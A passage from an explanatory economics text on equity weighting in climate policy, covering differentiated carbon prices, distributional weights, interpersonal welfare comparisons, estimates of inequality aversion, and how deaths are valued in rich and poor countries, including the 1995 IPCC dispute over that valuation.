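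Small transfers barely change the sum. If A sent C $20 billion, it would rise by only $0.2 billion. The objection therefore applies much more to a defender who promises to correct world inequality later than to one who promises only to compensate the losers from a single policy.

The same problem affects permit markets, in which governments fix total emissions, hand out permits and let countries trade them. Permits are valuable, so the way they are divided affects how rich each country is, and so which total is efficient. If negotiators fix the total first and then divide the permits however they like, the total may no longer be efficient.

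### Higher carbon prices for richer countries

If transfers are impossible, should the carbon price still be the same everywhere? Most economists assumed so until Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Who should abate carbon emissions*, showed that efficiency does not require it. Suppose that each country pays for its own cuts and that everyone's well-being counts equally. For any given total of emissions, well-being is highest when the last tonne cut reduces it by the same amount in every country. Otherwise, moving a tonne of cuts to the country where it hurts less would be an improvement. With u′ for marginal utility and P for a country's carbon price:

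u′(y_A) × P_A = u′(y_C) × P_C

P_A / P_C = u′(y_C) / u′(y_A) = (y_A / y_C)^η

At η = 1, A's price should be 20 times C's, and at η = 2 it should be 400 times C's. With the damages from the voting example and η = 1, the best prices are about $324 in A, $81 in B and $16 in C.

Chichilnisky and Heal's proof is more general, because it allows any weights on countries' well-being. Each set of weights leads to a different Pareto-efficient policy, in which each country's carbon price is inversely proportional to its weight times its marginal utility. A uniform price is also efficient, but without transfers it is optimal only under weights that make an extra dollar count the same everywhere, as Negishi weights do. Chichilnisky and Heal call that value judgment "most unattractive", and observe that it is implicit in models built to maximise world output. If countries can transfer money without limit,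 the planner moves income until an extra dollar is worth the same in every country, and then a uniform price is best. *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions* (Sheeran, 2006) explains the intuition behind the result, which the original proof left out.

Different prices waste money. With prices of $324 and $16, A could pay C $100 to cut one more tonne and cut one fewer itself. A would save $224, C would gain $84, and total emissions would stay the same. So, as the defenders of separation say, some policy with transfers is better than the best policy without them. But the trade is a transfer from A to C, and it helps C only because C did not already have to make that cut. If C had to charge $324 from the start, it would pay for the cut and receive nothing.

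### A utilitarian benchmark for emissions

In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (2021), Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues calculated how much each region would emit under this principle. They used Nordhaus's RICE model with η = 1.5 and equal weights on everyone's well-being, and chose a discount for impatience of 0.8% a year so that warming would peak at about 2°C. They ran the model once with a single carbon price and once with prices that could differ by region, with no transfers allowed in either run.

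| | One price everywhere | Prices may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Peak warming | 2.24°C | 1.99°C |
| Share of future emissions: United States | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of future emissions: European Union | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Share of future emissions: China | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Share of future emissions: India | 9.4% | 19.2% |
| Share of future emissions: Africa | 7.5% | 22.8% |
| Year the world stops emitting | 2095 | 2135 |

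When carbon prices can differ between regions, the world keeps emitting forty years longer than under a single price but warms less, because rich regions stop emitting almost at once. Cuts also reduce well-being less when richer people pay for them, so more cuts are worth making. With differing prices, Africa, India and the other poor countries of Asia are better off over the next half-century than they would be with no carbon price. Under a single price, they lose for decades before they gain.

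The model has the United States stop emitting in 2020, which did not happen. Budolfson and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which cutting emissions quickly is very expensive for wealthy regions. American emissions then last until 2045, and peak warming is 2.19°C, against 2.38°C with a single price, a smaller benefit than in the original version. A second model, FUND, also shifts emissions strongly towards developing countries.

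Budolfson and colleagues compared these paths with what countries emitted in 2019 and with their first pledges under the Paris Agreement. Every region was above its benchmark, with the United States and the European Union especially far above. Some earlier studies had judged the pledges of rich regions adequate and those of India and Africa less so. The benchmark reflects past emissions only indirectly, because countries that emitted a lot in the past tend to be rich now.

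### Emissions that move to cheaper places

Like Lang's simulations, these leave out the possibility that steel and cement plants would move to countries where carbon is cheap. Budolfson and colleagues answer that objection using research on carbon leakage, which distinguishes two ways that emissions cuts in one country can raise emissions in another. Firms may move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals. Lower demand for fossil fuels in the first country may also reduce their price, so other countries burn more.

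They report a consensus that the fuel-price effect is the larger of the two. That effect would disappear if every country accepted a limit on its total emissions, because cheap fuel could not then raise the world total. They consider the movement of firms a small problem that border charges on imports could handle.

The reply is convincing for a treaty with binding limits everywhere. It is weaker if countries only charge different taxes, since poor countries would then still have an incentive to burn more cheap coal. The prices in Lang's simulation, $338 in the United States and $5 in Africa, are also much further apart than any that firms have faced, so past experience with leakage may be a poor guide. Border charges would take away some of the advantage that a low price gives to exporters in poor countries.

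Budolfson and colleagues suggest that governments could avoid much of the problem by treating the benchmark as an initial allocation of permits and letting countries trade. Rich countries would pay poorer ones for the right to keep emitting for a while, and trade would bring carbon prices together. The IPCC (2007) described the ideal version, in which the allocation of permits makes the outcome fair and the market makes it efficient. It added that real permit markets fall short, partly because countries with many permits might be able to influence the price.

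*Problems of Equity and Efficiency*, a law article on international permit trading, is more doubtful. It argues that such schemes are hard to enforce and verify, which causes large inefficiencies and forces a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. A buyer in Country A cannot easily check that a seller in Country C has cut a tonne, and no court can make a government honour its limit. The more permits poor countries receive, the more the scheme depends on such sales. Permits could make transfers easier to agree on, but the money could still be misdirected, as aid can be.

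### The same benefit with four ways of paying

The effect of the weights cannot be judged until someone says who pays. In the three-country example, the benefit at η = 1 is always $355 billion. The table shows what happens when the $320 billion cost falls on different people, using the same weights:

| Who pays | Charge per person in A, B and C | Weighted cost | Highest cost that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
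| Everyone, in proportion to income | $865, $216, $43 | $320 billion | $355 billion |
| Only A | $3,200, $0, $0 | $79 billion | $1,440 billion |
| Everyone, the same amount | $213, $213, $213 | $637 billion | $179 billion |
| Everyone, in proportion to WTP | $621, $233, $62 | $368 billion | $309 billion |

Under the weighted test, the project passes easily if A pays and fails badly if everyone pays the same amount. It fails the unweighted test in every row, because its $309 billion in benefits is less than its $320 billion cost whoever pays. The two tests give the same result in the last row, as they always do when people pay in proportion to their benefits, because the weights then change total benefits and total costs by the same proportion. Kaplow's argument relies on this way of paying. Weights can change whether a project passes only where a government cannot arrange such payments.

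Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, prove a general version of this. Let w be each group's weight, p the fraction of the cost it pays and B′ the value it puts on one more unit of the public good. The best amount is the one at which

marginal cost = Σ wB′ / Σ wp

The denominator is the average weight of the people who pay. In the example it is 1 if they pay in proportion to income, 0.247 if only A pays and 1.99 if everyone pays the same amount. Using weights justifies more of the good than using the plain sum only when the fraction is larger than ΣB′. Lang's formula for a uniform carbon price has the same structure, with each country's share of the world's cuts in place of p.

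Hahn and Muller's model also shows where Chichilnisky and Heal's result comes from. If each group pays a fixed fraction of the total cost, wherever the cuts take place, the best policy makes every cut where it is cheapest, even with weights, so a single carbon price is right. Prices should differ when the cost of a particular cut falls on particular people, as when each country pays for its own cuts.

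They tested how the division of costs affects the result for an American proposal to lower the limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Their data cover about 242,000 households in 51 counties. Without weights, the benefits were $468 million and the costs $74 million, so the proposal passed easily. With η = 1.4 and weights on both benefits and costs, the proposal had a net benefit of $688 million under the most favourable division of the $74 million, and a net loss of $11.6 billion when every person paid the same amount.

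About $7 billion of that loss came from five households with almost no recorded income, because the formula gives such households enormous weights. If the median income is $70,000, someone with an income of $1 gets a weight of about six million, so a $100 charge counts as $600 million. Hahn and Muller call this the "dictator paradox", because a handful of people can decide the outcome. When they set a minimum charge per household, the policy failed once the minimum reached $17 a year. When they sorted households into four income groups and used each group's average income, the loss of $11.6 billion became a gain of $436 million.

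Some of this is due to the data. Few people live on $1 a year, and a household with no income this year may have savings, or may have a job next year. Hahn and Muller acknowledge that weights based on spending instead of income might give less dramatic results. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency limits the problem by assigning every household in the poorest 5% the income of a household at the 5th percentile. Hahn and Muller consider that arbitrary and do not endorse weights at all.

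Climate studies that use national averages avoid the paradox by leaving out the poorest households, since no country's average income is close to zero. These households may pay more for fuel when carbon has a price. Leaving them out is still easier to defend for costs than for climate damage, because a government that charges for carbon can return the revenue to its own citizens in equal amounts. This would leave most poor households better off, since they usually buy less energy than rich ones. Within a country, then, setting an efficient price and using transfers to make it fair can work if the government sends the money.

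## Comparing welfare between people and measuring inequality aversion

Equity weights are based on the assumption that a dollar benefits someone in Country C more than someone in Country A. This requires comparing welfare between people, which many economists have thought lies outside their science. Those who accept the comparison still have to decide how much more the dollar benefits the person in Country C, and estimates of η range from below 0.5 to above 3.

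### What Robbins refused to compare

English economists of the 1920s often argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound is worth less to a person who already has many. Robbins (1932) accepted that a person values each extra pound less than the last, but denied that this allows any conclusion about two people. Observers who disagree about whether someone prefers bread to cake can ask, or watch what the person buys. But Robbins argued that no test, not even a blood test, can settle whether a person with £1,000 gets more satisfaction from another pound than a person with £2,000.

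Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of a higher caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as everyone else. We could call the claim hateful, but we could not show it was false, just as we could not prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. Robbins therefore called such comparisons "essentially normative".

Robbins objected to economists presenting an ethical assumption as a scientific result, not to their comparing welfare between people. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he described himself as a provisional utilitarian and found most political calculations that treat people as unequal "morally revolting". An analyst can meet his objection by stating that equity weights assume people have an equal capacity for satisfaction.

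### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a society could do with rankings alone. Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, so the methods he studied use only the order in which each person places the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have (unrestricted domain).
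- It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking (weak Pareto).
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail (nondictatorship).
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

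Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people faces more than two options, no method meets all five.

Majority voting shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose three countries with one vote each must spend a fund on vaccines, sea walls or power lines. A ranks them in that order, B prefers sea walls, then power lines, then vaccines, and C prefers power lines, then vaccines, then sea walls. Vaccines beat sea walls, sea walls beat power lines, and power lines beat vaccines, each by two votes to one. Weitzman's vote on a single carbon price avoids such cycles because every country's preferences have a single peak.

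The theorem covers methods that use only rankings, so it does not make every worldwide total arbitrary. Rankings omit how much people gain or lose. When the project in the three-country example costs $320 billion, people in A oppose it and people in B and C favor it. Those rankings would be the same if each person in A lost $2.65 instead of $265. An equity-weighted sum takes the size of the loss into account, so the theorem does not apply to it.

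### What has to be comparable

In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numbers for each person's welfare and asked which features of the numbers are meaningful. Suppose a policy raises one person's welfare from 1 to 3 and lowers another's from 5 to 4. Total welfare rises by 1. If nothing ties the two scales together, an analyst could equally well multiply the second person's numbers by ten. That person's welfare then falls from 50 to 40, and the total falls by 8. The sum is therefore meaningful only if a unit of welfare is the same size for everyone.

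Sen found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's result, because the strengths must also be comparable between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes which rules then become possible:

| What an analyst can compare between people | A rule this allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
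| Who is better off | Maximin: choose the option whose worst-off person does best |
| Sizes of gains and losses | Utilitarian: add up welfare |
| Gains, levels and a common zero | Prioritarian: add up welfare with extra weight at low levels |

Utilitarian equity weights only require comparing people's gains and losses in welfare. An analyst has to know how much a dollar adds to the welfare of a person in C compared with a person in A, but does not need to know which of them is happier.

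How hard it is to compare welfare between people depends on what welfare is. If it is a feeling that only the person having it can observe, Robbins's problem remains. If it is the satisfaction of desires, an analyst could score each person's best possible outcome as 1 and worst as 0, but someone who enjoys only caviar would then count as deprived on a diet that satisfies a person with modest tastes. Measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, are easier to observe and treat people with modest tastes more fairly.

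Climate economists usually avoid these choices by giving everyone the same curve relating income to well-being. This is a strong assumption about two neighbours but a weaker one about national averages, where individual differences largely cancel out. To offset the twentyfold weight on C at η = 1, its 400 million people would need to get, on average, a twentieth as much well-being as people in A from the same income.

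### Harsanyi's case for adding

If welfare can be compared between people, outcomes can be ranked by the welfare of the worst-off person (maximin) as well as by the sum of everyone's welfare. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for the sum, starting from choices under risk. The argument uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility.

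In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sets out the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, and so does the ranking of gambles by overall goodness. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that, under these conditions, overall goodness must be a sum of individual utilities.

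An example with two people shows why. Option X gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second 0, option Y does the reverse, and option Z gives each of them 0.5. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both find the toss as good as Z, and the toss and Z must be equally good overall. Because overall goodness also follows expected utility, the value of Z is midway between the values of X and Y. A rule that gave extra weight to equality would value Z above that midpoint.

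The theorem does not fix the size of each person's unit of utility. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten changes none of their choices between gambles, so equal weights need a separate justification. Harsanyi's second argument provides one by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. In the three-country example, the observer has one chance in fifteen of living in A, two in three of living in B and four in fifteen of living in C. If η = 1 and everyone pays in proportion to income, the observer would accept a cost of up to about $355 billion, the same figure as the population average of income shares. John Rawls also reasoned from a position of ignorance, but he thought people there would consider only the worst place they might occupy. That reasoning would support any cost up to $444 billion, the most that people in C would accept. Harsanyi's observer must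 still judge what life in C is like for the people who live there, so the argument still relies on Robbins's comparison.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to society. Suppose two patients are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine. Giving it to the first patient is as good as giving it to the second, so by Harsanyi's conditions a coin toss is no better than handing it to the first. Diamond thought the toss better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. Defenders answer that being passed over without a chance is itself a harm. Giving the first patient the dose after a toss then differs from giving it without one, and Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but only because fairness now counts as part of each person's welfare.

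Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose a worker would accept a guaranteed $40,000 in place of a coin toss between $30,000 and $60,000. That choice fits η = 2. But the worker's well-being might rise with the logarithm of income, as at η = 1, and the worker might also dislike risk. In that case, adding up Harsanyi's utilities would not give the utilitarian total.

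Greaves replies that before decision theory nobody had given "well-being" a scale precise enough for this to be a factual mistake, and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". The worker's case supports this view. A critic could say that society adds up logarithmic well-being with extra priority for the worse off, and Harsanyi could say that it adds up utilities with η = 2, yet both could weight a dollar by one over income squared. A question about evidence remains. If people avoid gambles partly because they hate suspense, their insurance choices are a poor guide to how much a dollar matters to the poor.

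### Whether a dollar sum avoids the comparison

Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, point out that an "unweighted" analysis gives everyone's dollars equal weight. Equal weights imply either that an extra dollar does as much for someone on $3,000 as for someone on $60,000 or, as with Negishi weights, that society cares less about the poorer person's well-being. They prove that the sum of dollar gains and losses agrees in every situation with a standard additive social welfare function only if that function is indifferent to how money is distributed.

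Equal weights would be right if governments had already redistributed money as well as possible, but no one can claim they have done so worldwide. As Stanton pointed out, recommending a project because of its dollar total also involves comparing welfare between people, so Robbins's argument applies as much to that recommendation as to an equity-weighted one.

The dollar sum does not satisfy Arrow's conditions either. It can produce cycles when prices change, as in Boadway's example, and also when they don't. Suppose Ann has an income of $20,000 and will live to 80, and Bob has $60,000 and will live to 60. Both judge a life by multiplying income by years. Ann would pay up to $33,333 to swap circumstances with Bob, and Bob would need $25,000 to agree, so the swap has a net benefit of $8,333. Swapping again then has the same net benefit and returns them to where they began.

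Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that such cycles can arise among people with identical tastes, whether the analyst counts in money or in years of life. Giving each person a fixed weight does not prevent the cycles. The weights have to change with people's circumstances, as they do when the analyst derives them from one social welfare function.

### The unit as a hidden set of weights

Some economists propose replacing dollars with healthy years of life, on the grounds that a year matters equally to everyone. Suppose a person in any country values a healthy year at twice their annual income. The harm in the three-country example is then worth 1.8 days of healthy life to a person in A, 2.7 days in B and 3.7 days in C:

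| | Country A | Country B | Country C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total WTP (billions of dollars) | 60 | 225 | 24 | 309 |
| Share of the dollar total | 19% | 73% | 8% | |
| Total WTP (millions of healthy years) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Share of the healthy-year total | 4% | 63% | 33% | |

The shares in the last row exactly match those from equity weights at η = 1. Fleurbaey and Hammitt explain that this is because the dollar value of a healthy year rises in proportion to income, as we saw with the week of fever. Changing the unit therefore implicitly changes the weights.

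Dollars and healthy years each disadvantage people who have little of them. Poor people offer few dollars because they have few, and people who expect short lives tend to offer few years for the same reason. The sum of healthy years is also the same whether two people each live to 60 or one dies at 40 and the other at 80. Fleurbaey and Hammitt prefer to keep dollars, which are familiar, and state the weights. They suggest that public bodies publish tables of weights for several ethical positions, so that analysts don't have to derive their own.

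### Ways to estimate η

People's saving choices are one source of evidence about η. Someone with a high η is reluctant to consume less now in order to consume more later, so their saving responds little to interest rates. If a one-point rise in the interest rate makes consumption grow half a point faster, η is 2. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tomáš Havránek and colleagues of studies measuring this response found an average of about half a point. But people who cannot borrow, or who save out of habit, respond weakly whatever their η.

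Insurance, investments and experiments show how people deal with risk. For the worker facing a coin toss between $30,000 and $60,000, the equally good certain income is $45,000 at η = 0, about $42,400 at η = 1 and $40,000 at η = 2. In 2022, Ali Elminejad, Havránek and Zuzana Irsova corrected a large set of published estimates for selective reporting and found average values of about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The finance figures may reflect the behavior of stock markets more than the value of income.

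Tax schedules reveal η if governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of well-being. The formula is then:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If taxes are set to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone, an average tax rate of 20% and a marginal rate of 30% imply η = 1.6. In 2005, David Evans calculated an average η of about 1.4 for twenty rich countries. But governments also set tax rates to win votes and to avoid discouraging work. This method gives η = 1 for any flat tax, even if the legislators who chose it cared nothing about equal sacrifice.

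Foreign aid is the most relevant evidence on η for valuing a global harm, but also the hardest to interpret. Suppose half of each aid dollar reaches people in C, and A gives until another dollar would do as much good at home. If A cares as much about foreigners as about its own citizens, its current aid budget implies η = 0.23. If A gives foreigners' well-being a tenth of the weight it gives its own citizens', the same budget implies η = 1, and at a hundredth, η = 1.8. Small aid budgets are therefore evidence about indifference to foreigners at least as much as about how the value of a dollar changes with income.

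Researchers can also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and compare the answers with their incomes. The Treasury's figure of 1.3 comes from such work by Richard Layard and colleagues. This method relies on people using the scale in the same way, and Fleurbaey and Hammitt warn that two people with the same tastes and similar lives may still choose different scores. The Treasury's other figure, 1.5, is from a 2019 meta-analysis in which Ben Groom and David Maddison pooled several kinds of British evidence, including taxes, saving and insurance. It is probably the best single figure for one rich country. Applying it worldwide assumes that the same curve holds for incomes as low as C's $3,000 a year.

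When people are asked about inequality itself, their answers depend on the question. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that estimates of inequality aversion are usually 0.1 to 0.5 when respondents consider taking money from a richer person and giving part of it to a poorer one. The estimates range from 1 to more than 3 when respondents choose between a richer, less equal society and a poorer, more equal one.

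### What the British survey measured

Layard and Oparina estimate a parameter, α, that differs from η but is easy to mistake for it. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,068 British adults for them, asking how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, if a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 100. The median answer was 83 for a rise from 3 to 4, falling to 49 for a rise from 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina use α to summarise this pattern and put it at 0.48.

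The parameter α describes how much less people value a gain in satisfaction when it goes to someone who is already satisfied. In the terms used for equity weights, it is the extra priority that a prioritarian gives to the worse off. It does not measure how much satisfaction a dollar buys, which η describes. Someone who used 0.48 as η would value the shared harm at $306 billion, slightly less than the plain dollar sum.

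Used properly, the parameter multiplies the weights by a further factor. If life satisfaction averaged 7 in A and 4 in C, that factor would be 1.3 at α = 0.48, and a dollar in C would count 26 times as much as one in A at η = 1, up from 20. Raising η to 2 without that factor would make a dollar in C count 400 times as much as one in A, so uncertainty about η matters far more than uncertainty about α.

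The survey's estimate also depends on how well respondents understood the questions. About a fifth said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers imply an α of −0.10, against 0.61 among those who found the questions completely clear. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 is too low. A study that offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction found much stronger aversion to inequality. Its results imply that a rise from 8 to 10 is worth 2% to 13% as much as a rise from 2 to 4, whereas Layard and Oparina's figure is above 50%. Neither study measures how much British people care about inequality between countries.

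### From η = 1 to η = 2

Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 2, and within that range the total for the three-country example more than doubles, from $355 billion to $807 billion at world average income. The increase exaggerates the effect on decisions, because a higher η also raises the weighted cost. The last column below shows the largest cost at which the project would pass if everyone paid in proportion to income:

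| η | Weighted value of the harm (billions) | Largest cost that passes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $309 | $309 |
| 0.5 | $307 | $331 |
| 1 | $355 | $355 |
| 1.5 | $491 | $381 |
| 2 | $807 | $405 |
| 3 | $3,099 | $434 |

As η grows, the last column approaches $444 billion, because the result comes to depend only on the effects on people in C, as it would under maximin. Disagreement about η therefore matters only modestly when everyone shares the cost in this way, but far more when A pays for everything.

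### One number for time, people and risk

Standard climate models use the same η for weights, discounting and risk. Raising η from 1 to 2 to give C's losses more weight therefore also lowers the present value of a dollar received in fifty years from 37 cents to 14 cents, if incomes grow at 2% a year.

Harsanyi's impartial observer is the best reason to use a single parameter for aversion to risk, inequality between countries and inequality between generations. An observer who might turn out to be anybody would see living in a poor country, being born into a poor generation and having bad luck as the same kind of risk. But a single parameter does not fit people's actual choices well, since estimates differ so much by method. People can also have separate reasons for disliking uncertainty in their own lives and inequality between strangers. Separate parameters allow for this, but each one has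 to be justified.

Even with separate parameters, the choices of their values are not independent. Maya Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) connects the discount rate to how a government weighs young and old people alive today. Suppose a 20-year-old can save at 4% a year, and so is indifferent between $1 today and $4.80 at 60. A government that discounts at 2% values $4.80 for a 60-year-old forty years from now as much as $2.17 for a 60-year-old today. If it also respects the 20-year-old's own choices, it must value $1 for a 20-year-old today as much as $2.17 for a 60-year-old today, and so should want to move money from old to young.

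A government that does not want to redistribute from the old to the young should use the 4% rate. Economists often defend a low discount rate as fair to future generations, but Eden's argument shows that it also implies weights among the living. An analyst who discounts below the market rate therefore cannot also claim to treat every dollar alike today, which is the converse of Stanton's complaint about Negishi weights.

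### Willingness to pay behind a veil of ignorance

An analyst could let the public choose the weights by asking what people would pay if they did not know who they would be. The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Preferences Behind a Veil of Ignorance* describes work by Chilton and co-authors in which the WTP question puts each respondent in the role of Harsanyi's observer. Respondents know how a project's benefits and taxes would fall on each position, but not which position will be theirs, and they state the highest cost that society should bear for the project. Dividing that cost by the number of people gives the respondent's WTP.

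Asking altruistic people in the ordinary way can bias the total. They may offer extra money because a project helps others and forget that those others will also be taxed for it. Behind the veil, respondents have to consider both the benefits and the taxes. Everyone's answer also counts equally whatever their income, and the total still reflects how strongly people feel. If three respondents in the example named limits of $309 billion, $355 billion and $405 billion, the average would be $356 billion.

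Those three limits are the answers that self-interested people would give at η = 0, 1 and 2 if everyone paid in proportion to income. The veil still requires a value of η, but respondents choose it, and their answers will mix their attitude to risk with their concern for others. Chilton and co-authors tested the approach in a laboratory experiment and a field survey and found it feasible and less biased. Using it for a global harm would be much harder, because someone in Country A would have to imagine living on $3,000 a year, and most of the people whose answers should count live elsewhere.

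## Valuing deaths in rich and poor countries

The weights matter most when a harm kills people. *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024) attributes more than half of the social cost of carbon that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 2023 to deaths. Many people who accept that a house is worth more money in a rich country than in a poor one reject the same claim about a life.

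Economists value deaths with the value per statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose employers in Country A have to pay workers an extra $900 a year to take a job that raises their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, there will be one extra death a year on average, and together they receive an extra $9 million a year, so the VSL is $9 million. Researchers can also survey people about what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* covers both methods.

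### Transferring a value to a poorer country

Most countries have no reliable VSL of their own, as Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, point out. Analysts usually take a figure from a rich country and scale it by income:

VSL in country i = VSL in the rich country × (yᵢ / y_rich)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity of the VSL. If ε = 1, someone with half the income has half the VSL. If ε = 1.5, they have about a third of the VSL, because poorer people then give up a smaller share of their income for the same gain in safety.

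*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for transferring the American VSL to poor households in Ghana and Kenya. The American VSL is $9.4 million and income is $57,878 per head. The households consume about $751 per person a year, adjusted for local prices, so American income is 77 times their consumption. At ε = 1, the transferred VSL is $9.4 million divided by 77, or about $122,000. At ε = 1.5, the divisor is 677 and the VSL is about $14,000.

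The EPA assumes an elasticity of 1, while a 2019 review by Lisa Robinson and co-authors recommends 1.5 for applying US estimates to low- and middle-income countries. The review found only 26 studies in such countries and none in the poorest group, so there is very little evidence for choosing an elasticity there.

### The 1995 dispute

In 1995 the IPCC was preparing its second assessment of climate change. David Pearce, Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and others, who wrote its chapter on social costs, suggested that a country's VSL is roughly proportional to its income. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that their figures ran from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones.

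The Global Commons Institute, a small pressure group in London, campaigned against the chapter. Its *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1995) reprints a letter that India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, sent to other governments in March of that year. Nath called the cost-benefit procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to income. He added that developing countries had not caused climate change, and that converting their losses to US dollars at market exchange rates understated them.

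In July, government delegates met in Geneva to approve a summary of the IPCC chapter. India, China, Brazil, Cuba and others refused. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the highest. David Pearce told a journalist that this was "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked for one, that averaging the values would barely change the conclusions, and that there was no scientific reason to use the highest value for everyone.

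That September, the campaigners set out their case in detail in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper 1995). They argued that willingness to pay is the wrong measure for a harm that other people inflict. They preferred willingness to accept, which victims' incomes do not limit, and expected it to be close to rich-country values everywhere, but their own survey covered only a small sample in Britain and asked about malaria. They also argued that rich countries should use their own compensation rates because their consumption had caused most of the damage, and that people in poor countries would be richer by 2050 and so would pay more for safety.

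Meyer and Cooper started from Fankhauser's estimate and changed one assumption at a time. These are their central figures for 2050:

| Change added at each step | World damage (billions of 1988 dollars) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Fankhauser's estimate | $270 | 1.3% |
| Stronger warming | $485 | 2.3% |
| Every death valued at $1.5 million | $838 | 4% |
| Other losses valued at rich-country rates | $1,542 | 7% |
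| Deaths from malnutrition and malaria, and the costs of migration | $11,217 | 53% |

Valuing deaths equally raised the total by 73% and more than tripled the damage in poorer countries. The much larger jump in the last row comes mostly from an assumed five million extra deaths a year from malnutrition, a very high forecast. The value assigned to each death also matters, since five million deaths add $7.5 trillion at $1.5 million each but only $0.5 trillion at $100,000 each. David Pearce's claim that a common value would change little was therefore reasonable for the deaths in his chapter, if the common value was an average. The claim does not hold if climate change kills millions of people in poor countries.

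The campaigners also found an arithmetic mistake. Damage in poor countries had been adjusted for local prices but divided by national output at market exchange rates. For China this gave a loss of 4.7% of output instead of 0.7%. Tol called it a "slip in the literature". Correcting it lowered the estimated losses of poor countries, the opposite of what the campaigners had hoped for.

The governments eventually got a new summary, but the chapter did not change. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* states that economists disagree on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that "the value of life has meaning beyond monetary valuation". It explains that using a global average value for every death could leave total damage unchanged while increasing poor countries' share of it, and that using the rich-country value for every death would multiply the total several times.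 The IPCC also declined to endorse any range for the damage done by a tonne of carbon, for which published estimates then ran from $5 to $125.

David Pearce replied in 1996 that the chapter had only reported what studies in different countries had found. Broome agrees that critics misread the chapter, which used "value" to mean the money people would pay, not how much good it does to save them. The chapter also noted that if VSLs are proportional to income and the analyst weights dollars inversely to income, the weighted values are equal everywhere. But it used the word "value" carelessly, and its authors did little to correct the misunderstanding. *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1998) answered the critics formally, showing that damage estimates are quite sensitive to equity weights, to the unit values, to the choice between willingness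 to pay and willingness to accept, and to who is accountable for the harm.

### When every death gets the same weighted value

The chapter's remark about weights is a special case of the condition that Anthoff and Tol gave, under which equity weights amount to one world price. If V is the VSL at the reference income R, the weighted VSL in country i is:

weighted VSL = V × (yᵢ/R)^ε × (R/yᵢ)^η = V × (yᵢ/R)^(ε − η)

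If ε = η, the exponent is zero and every death counts the same. If ε is larger than η, deaths in rich countries still count for more after weighting. If ε is smaller, deaths in poor countries count for more. The table uses the incomes of the three-country example, a VSL of $9 million in A, and A's income as the reference:

| | Death in A | Death in B | Death in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, η = 1 | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
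| ε = 1.5, η = 1 | $9 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |
| ε = 1, η = 1.4 | $9 million | $15.7 million | $29.8 million |

The last row uses the EPA's elasticity and the η from the 2023 American guidance on weights, so one death in C counts as much as 3.3 deaths in A. Someone who thinks all deaths should count equally could see this as a reason to reject either the elasticity or η.

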